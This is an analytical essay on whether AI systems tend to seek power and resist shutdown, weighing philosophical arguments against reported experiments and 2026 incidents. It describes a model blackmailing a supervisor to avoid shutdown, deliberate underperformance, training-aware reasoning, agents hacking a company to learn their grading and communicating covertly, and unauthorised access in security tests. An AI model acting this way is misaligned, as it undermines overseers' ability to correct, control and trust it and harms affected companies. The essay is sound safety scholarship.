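In the shutdown tests, no one in the scenario was working against the model. Thorstad also describes an earlier test of Claude 4, in which the model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is closer to the second claim, because the model tried to change another party's decision, not just interfere with the mechanism for carrying it out. However, the researchers designed the scenario so that the model would discover a threat and a way to respond to it at the same time.

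Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a 2025 test in which GPT-5 deliberately underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals that the testers wrote into its instructions significantly affected how deceptive it was. This is some evidence that the model was acting to pursue the goal, since behaviour unrelated to the goal shouldn't have changed with it. It could also mean that the model took a forceful instruction as permission to deceive.

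Evidence from outside such scenarios also suggests that models are trying to complete the task. Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos 5.1 and found unwanted actions in fewer than one completion in 10,000. It judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own, and reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5. The monitoring didn't find either model deliberately underperforming. Low rates in ordinary work are weak evidence about how models respond to shutdowns, though, because ordinary work rarely includes one.

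Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to protect other models. The researchers suggested that the models may be reproducing patterns from human writing, since people try to save those they love and even strangers, or that they may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The behaviour is hard to explain as a means to the model's own task unless the model needed the others to finish it. If it didn't, the study gives a reason not to assume that a model that resists its own shutdown is reasoning about its goals.

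### Models that think about their own training

Training can change an agent's goals, so an agent that wants to keep them has a reason to influence its training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research describe a language model reasoning about this, which they call *update-aware reasoning*. They noticed it while reading transcripts of ordinary tests. GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that someone might use its output for training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes considered what kind of agent it wanted to become and took this into account when deciding what to do.

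Højmark and Newman hadn't tried to produce this behaviour, and the tests in which they found it didn't mention training or future models. In their examples, the model seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well in training to keep those goals.

Even a good goal could lead to bad behaviour in this way. A model in training might have to choose between the answer it believes and the one it thinks its trainers expect. It might give one dishonest answer, the expected one, because it reasons that this will keep training from making it less honest. Gallow's agent with two buttons did better to act on its present desire and let the desire change, but an agent that cares about how honest it will be over thousands of later answers might choose differently.

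The GLM-5.3 observation concerns the second claim more than the first, because a model that steers its own training makes its future behaviour depend less on what its trainers choose. The observation did not come from a controlled experiment. Højmark and Newman say "occasionally" and give no rate in their summary, and a model can write down a consideration without acting on it. Researchers could test for an effect by telling a model in some sessions that its output will be used for training and in others that it won't. If the model acts differently when told its output will be used, and doesn't just write different things, then the prospect of training is affecting its behaviour.

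Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed from a habit, acquired in reinforcement learning, of working out what a grader will reward. Researchers at OpenAI saw such reasoning become elaborate by the end of a training run aimed at capabilities. In some scenarios they found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. Once a model has learned to consider what earns a reward, it is a short step to considering how the reward will change it.

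### Telling four explanations apart

A model that resists shutdown may have worked out that it can't achieve some goal if it is off, as instrumental convergence predicts. It may instead be imitating its training data, which include many stories in which a machine fights to survive. One reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post remarked that people hardly ever write "allow yourself to be shut down" except in such stories. The model may also have a trained habit of finishing tasks, so that it works round a shutdown notice as it would a missing file, without considering what being off would mean. Or it may have misread its instructions as telling it to carry on.

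These explanations can be true together, and a model's own account of its reasons may not settle the matter. But they make different predictions about what would happen if the experimenter changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the test | Means to an end | Imitation of text | Habit of finishing | Misread instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| another system will finish the job just as well | stops | continues | continues | continues |
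| the notice uses dry technical language | continues | weakens | continues | continues |
| the task is done, but the model has a longer-term goal | continues | continues | stops | stops |
| the model first states correctly that the shutdown takes priority | may continue | may continue | may continue | stops |

Existing experiments cover only parts of this table. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a shutdown after the task was done, but their model had no longer-term goal left to pursue, so every explanation except imitation predicted that it would comply. Telling the model that it would be wiped and replaced made the story more dramatic but didn't bring resistance back. That counts a little against imitation, though the instructions in that version were so explicit that they might have suppressed resistance whatever its cause. Grok 4 resisted in two thirds of runs after Schlatter and colleagues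 told it that a shutdown mattered more than the task. This is hard to attribute to misreading the instructions, but a strong habit would explain it at least as well as a plan.

The third row needs a goal that doesn't come from the instructions, because otherwise the model faces a conflict between two things the user has said. One reader suggested using further training to give the model a goal. For example, the experimenter could train it to care about keeping a set of records accurate, give it an unrelated task, and announce the shutdown after it finished the task. If the model then resisted, it would be because it cared about the records or because it was imitating, and dry wording would help to separate the two.

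How strongly a model resists shutdown would also help show why it resists. An agent that treats staying on as a means to an end should try harder when more is at stake and give up when resisting would sacrifice too much. With fifty problems left, it should accept a greater loss to avoid shutdown than with one left. A model with a habit of finishing, or one acting on the belief that the user wants it to carry on, might behave the same way in both cases.

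Testing for option preservation would take a different experiment, because all of these models were protecting something they were about to use. The experimenter could let a model give up a few points of its score to keep access to tools it doesn't need for its present task. If it did so only when it was unsure what the next task would be, it would be acting as if it wanted the tools in case they became useful. If it did so even when it knew that no other task was coming, it would have learned to value access to the tools for its own sake. To test whether a model also tries to limit the effect of others' choices, the experimenter could let it give up points to remove a reviewer's veto, and vary whether the reviewer tended to stop good work or bad. An agent that reasons about its goal should give up points to remove the veto only if the reviewer tends to stop good work.

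All these comparisons assume that the model treats the situation as real. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a language model to classify Gemini's reasoning in the runs where Gemini didn't comply. In 33 per cent of them, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. In the version with a warning, there were fewer failures, but the share rose to 89 per cent. A model that treats the task as a puzzle may resist because resisting looks like the solution, whatever it would do if the shutdown were real. Experimenters can reduce this problem by hiding the comparison in routine work, where the shutdown is a scheduled restart mentioned in passing, and by checking whether the results differ between runs with and without stated suspicion. The second check works only as long as models write their suspicions down.

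## From a tendency to the disempowerment of people

A language model that answers a few more maths problems after a shutdown notice harms nobody. To get from behaviour like this to a catastrophe takes several further steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a leading version of the argument in 2021, and Thorstad restates it as six claims about what will happen by 2070:

| Premise | What it claims |
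|---|---|
| Possibility | People will be able to build, and afford, powerful AI systems that act as agents. |
| Incentives | They will have strong incentives to do so. |
| Alignment Difficulty | Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. |
| Power-Seeking | Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. |
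| Disempowerment | The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power. |
| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe. |

A system is misaligned if it has goals that people didn't intend or wouldn't want. An existential catastrophe either ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

Instrumental convergence supports the middle of the argument. Carlsmith says that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, so a system with bad objectives will generally have an incentive to gain and keep it. This also bears on Alignment Difficulty, because if nearly every useful goal gives a system a reason to seek power, designers have few goals to choose from that would make a system both useful and harmless.

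Option preservation is relevant to Power-Seeking because a system pursuing a goal has a reason to keep running and to keep its money and computers. It could do some of this without limiting anyone else's choices, for example by making a backup of itself. The conflict with people comes from the other claim, that the system has a reason to limit the effect of others' choices. If it expects people to retrain it or switch it off, it has a reason to make their decision ineffective. Disempowerment requires the same thing on a vastly larger scale, with people unable to change the outcome by any means and never regaining the ability.

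Carlsmith states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so we can multiply their probabilities. If each of the six premises had a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true would be only 26 per cent.

Critics have disputed the first and last steps of the argument. Some doubt that anyone will build powerful enough systems by 2070. Others say that a future without humanity might not be a catastrophe, for example because our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Adam Bales distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Thorstad concentrates on the steps in between.

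### From a salary to world domination

Thorstad extends the distinction between what is valuable to have and what an agent will pursue by adding a claim about how far the agent will go. His own attitude to money illustrates all three claims:

| Claim | About artificial agents | About a person and money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some things would help agents with most goals. | Money would help with many of his goals. |
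| Goal Pursuit | Many agents are likely to pursue those things. | He works for a monthly salary. |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Many are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. | He seeks total control over everyone else. |

The first claim isn't enough to predict that Thorstad would rob a bank, which he says he wouldn't do even if he could get away with it. We would also have to know how he weighs money against his other values. He does pursue money, but we can't infer from that how much harm he would do to get it. Most people want some power, but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

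Even if we know that an agent will seek resources, we know little about how much it will take, as a simple model shows. Suppose an agent gains √*s* from taking a share *s* of the world's resources, so each extra bit is worth less than the last, and it counts the harm to people as *w* × *s*. Its best share is 1/(4*w*²), or everything if that exceeds 1.

| Weight the agent gives to the harm (*w*) | Share it takes |
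|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 1/2 or less | 100% |

All these agents pursue resources at some expense to people, but only those in the last row leave us with nothing. In Thorstad's terms, those agents show *catastrophic underweighting*, because they give far too little weight to human disempowerment. He also describes *rapid swamping*, in which an agent values something else so much that getting it outweighs the harm. If we double the value of resources in the model, an agent with a weight of 1 also takes everything.

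This is why Thorstad isn't satisfied by evidence that training often produces misaligned systems. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned but not a threat. The argument works only if training produces systems whose goals are wrong enough, and in the relevant way, for them to accept the disempowerment of humanity.

Carlsmith's premise is weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit in one way, though. It is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents. If companies deployed 1,000 systems and each independently had one chance in 1,000 of seeking power in a dangerous way, the probability that at least one would do so is 63 per cent. Copies of one model aren't independent, so the real figure could be much lower. Even so, a defender could give up the claim about most agents and still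 worry about a few, but would then need evidence about those few. General arguments about what helps with most goals don't provide that evidence.

### What the shutdown theorems support

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of *premise shifting*. Their theorems are about avoiding shutdown, and he thinks they most naturally support the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity is likely to resist being switched off. That claim would answer the objection that we could simply unplug such an agent, so it helps with Disempowerment. But it assumes that the agent has such goals, which Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was supposed to establish.

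Turner and colleagues go further, conjecturing that patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad considers two arguments from the theorems to this conclusion. The first is that an agent should take as many resources as possible, both to widen its own options and to stop people from using the resources to restrict them. He replies by citing Gallow's doubts about whether removing people would preserve options at all, and adds that an agent could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that agents with more options have more power. But in these theorems, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales can seek power without threatening anyone.

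The charge is fair if the theorems are meant to prove Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but it understates what they could contribute. If they apply at all, they also apply to agents with harmless goals, and such an agent could come into conflict with people just because those people want to switch it off. Its resistance to shutdown would then come before any wish to disempower people and might help to cause that wish.

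Whether this tendency would lead an agent to disempower people depends on how people respond to its first steps. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing a task, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it disables the switch and people do little in response, its chance of finishing rises to 99 per cent. Trying to take control of everything could then add at most one percentage point. If failure meant certain shutdown, the attempt would make sense only if the agent was more than 99 per cent sure to succeed.

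Suppose people respond to the disabled switch by cutting off the building's electricity, which lowers the agent's chance of finishing to 40 per cent. An agent that foresees this does best to leave the switch alone and keep its 90 per cent chance, unless an attempt to take control is even more likely to succeed. An agent that doesn't foresee it will disable the switch, and then has a reason to try to take control if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. Avoiding shutdown can therefore lead to disempowering people, but the theorems leave out the human reactions that determine whether it would.

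### How much probability is enough?

Tarsney says that exact probabilities in a sense do not matter when the outcome could be a catastrophe. A 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This is surely right as a matter of caution. If Carlsmith's five other premises each had a probability of 80 per cent, a 50 per cent chance of Power-Seeking would give all six premises together a probability of 16 per cent, and even a 10 per cent chance would give them 3 per cent.

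But the formal results don't establish the 50 per cent figure. In Gallow's model, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one of them would give power away. A tendency to choose the more powerful of two options is also much weaker than a tendency to seek power over humanity. Thorstad could agree that a moderate probability would matter and still ask why we should believe the probability is that high.

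Tarsney would answer that it is hard to remove a tendency and to know that we have removed it. If intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and giving an agent the right ones is difficult, then its makers shouldn't be extremely confident, before they deploy it, that they have trained a default tendency out of it. He is unsure how difficult this will be, and cites an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that agents built on language models are easier to align than those trained by reinforcement learning.

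Passing a test is reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have failed it. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new system would seize control if it could, and that a harmless system always passes our tests. A pass lowers our estimate to about 2 per cent if a dangerous system would pass only 10 per cent of the time, but only to about 18 per cent if it would pass 90 per cent of the time because it behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

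In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. This supports Tarsney's point about confidence, but it doesn't show that the tendency exists. Someone who starts with an estimate of 1 per cent instead of 20 won't reach a high one just because the tests are poor.

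Another reply is that Thorstad's comparison with people is misleading. A person who tries to take over a country risks prison or death, has to depend on allies, and gives up a quiet life. A system with a good chance of lasting control would face less danger from others afterwards. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power supports this reply, since an agent that could bring about almost anything it wanted would have little reason to prefer a more limited position.

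This reply weakens the inference from how rarely people seek world power to how rarely AI systems would. But it doesn't answer the bank example, because Thorstad has already stipulated that he would get away with the robbery. Concern for other people stops him, and a better chance of success doesn't remove that concern. The reply therefore makes an agent's values matter more, because when outside restraints weaken, more depends on whether those values restrain it.

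### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Thorstad expects language models to have such restraints. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Real systems have made smaller mistakes of this kind. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks such failures are easy to understand when designers have to turn their wishes into a formula, but that language models grasp what people mean. GPT-4o refused the tumour plan and explained to him that collecting keys without opening the chests would defeat the object of the game.

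The events of 2026 count against this argument. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Some agents also used an old wiki to communicate with one another, although they weren't supposed to. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports that agents were working together before the attack.

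The agents pursued the grade instead of the work, much like the agent with the bucket. They almost certainly understood what an evaluation is for, since GPT-4o, a much weaker model, could explain why hoarding keys misses the point. A system can apparently know what people want well enough to describe it and still do something else when given a task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real companies' computers during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. The testers had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. This makes the cases weaker evidence of bad values, since an agent that believes it is attacking a simulation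 doesn't think it is hurting anyone. But Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it judged their behaviour misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second is close to what Thorstad thought good understanding would prevent. The post also covers a case that a configuration error can't explain, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

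After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar behaviour, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring about how much damage had already happened, but we can't infer from it how often a model takes such an opportunity when it has one, because the search covered many kinds of work in which there may have been nothing to break into.

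These agents did something like robbing the bank: they took access that belonged to others because it was useful for a task. This is evidence for Goal Pursuit, one of Thorstad's three claims, even at other people's expense, and it makes his own scruples a poor guide to how AI systems behave. But the agents' aims were narrow. An agent trying to find out how a test is graded has no further use for a company's computers once it succeeds, let alone for control of the world. The incidents don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though they remove one of Thorstad's reasons for doubting it.

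### Safe because they can't, or because they won't

Companies have begun to publish arguments that their models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model everywhere is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the report rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Its argument therefore depends mostly on the claims about the models' abilities and alignment.

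Anthropic combines four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests, to argue that hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons, but if a model that hid its goals well enough could defeat several at once, the combination would be little better than the best single line.

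METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

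The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They also did not conclude that the models *are* misaligned.

Whether a low risk stays low as models become more capable depends on why it is low. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of having goals that would lead it to cause a catastrophe if it could, and an independent 1 per cent chance of being able to. The risk is then 0.2 per cent. If a later model has the same chance of bad goals but a 30 per cent chance of being able to act on them, the risk is 6 per cent, even though alignment is no worse. Jurkovic and colleagues mostly doubted that the July models were powerful enough. In Carlsmith's terms, this leaves Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking open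 for later models.

The limits of what models can do are getting harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although METR still thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in the risk from misalignment.
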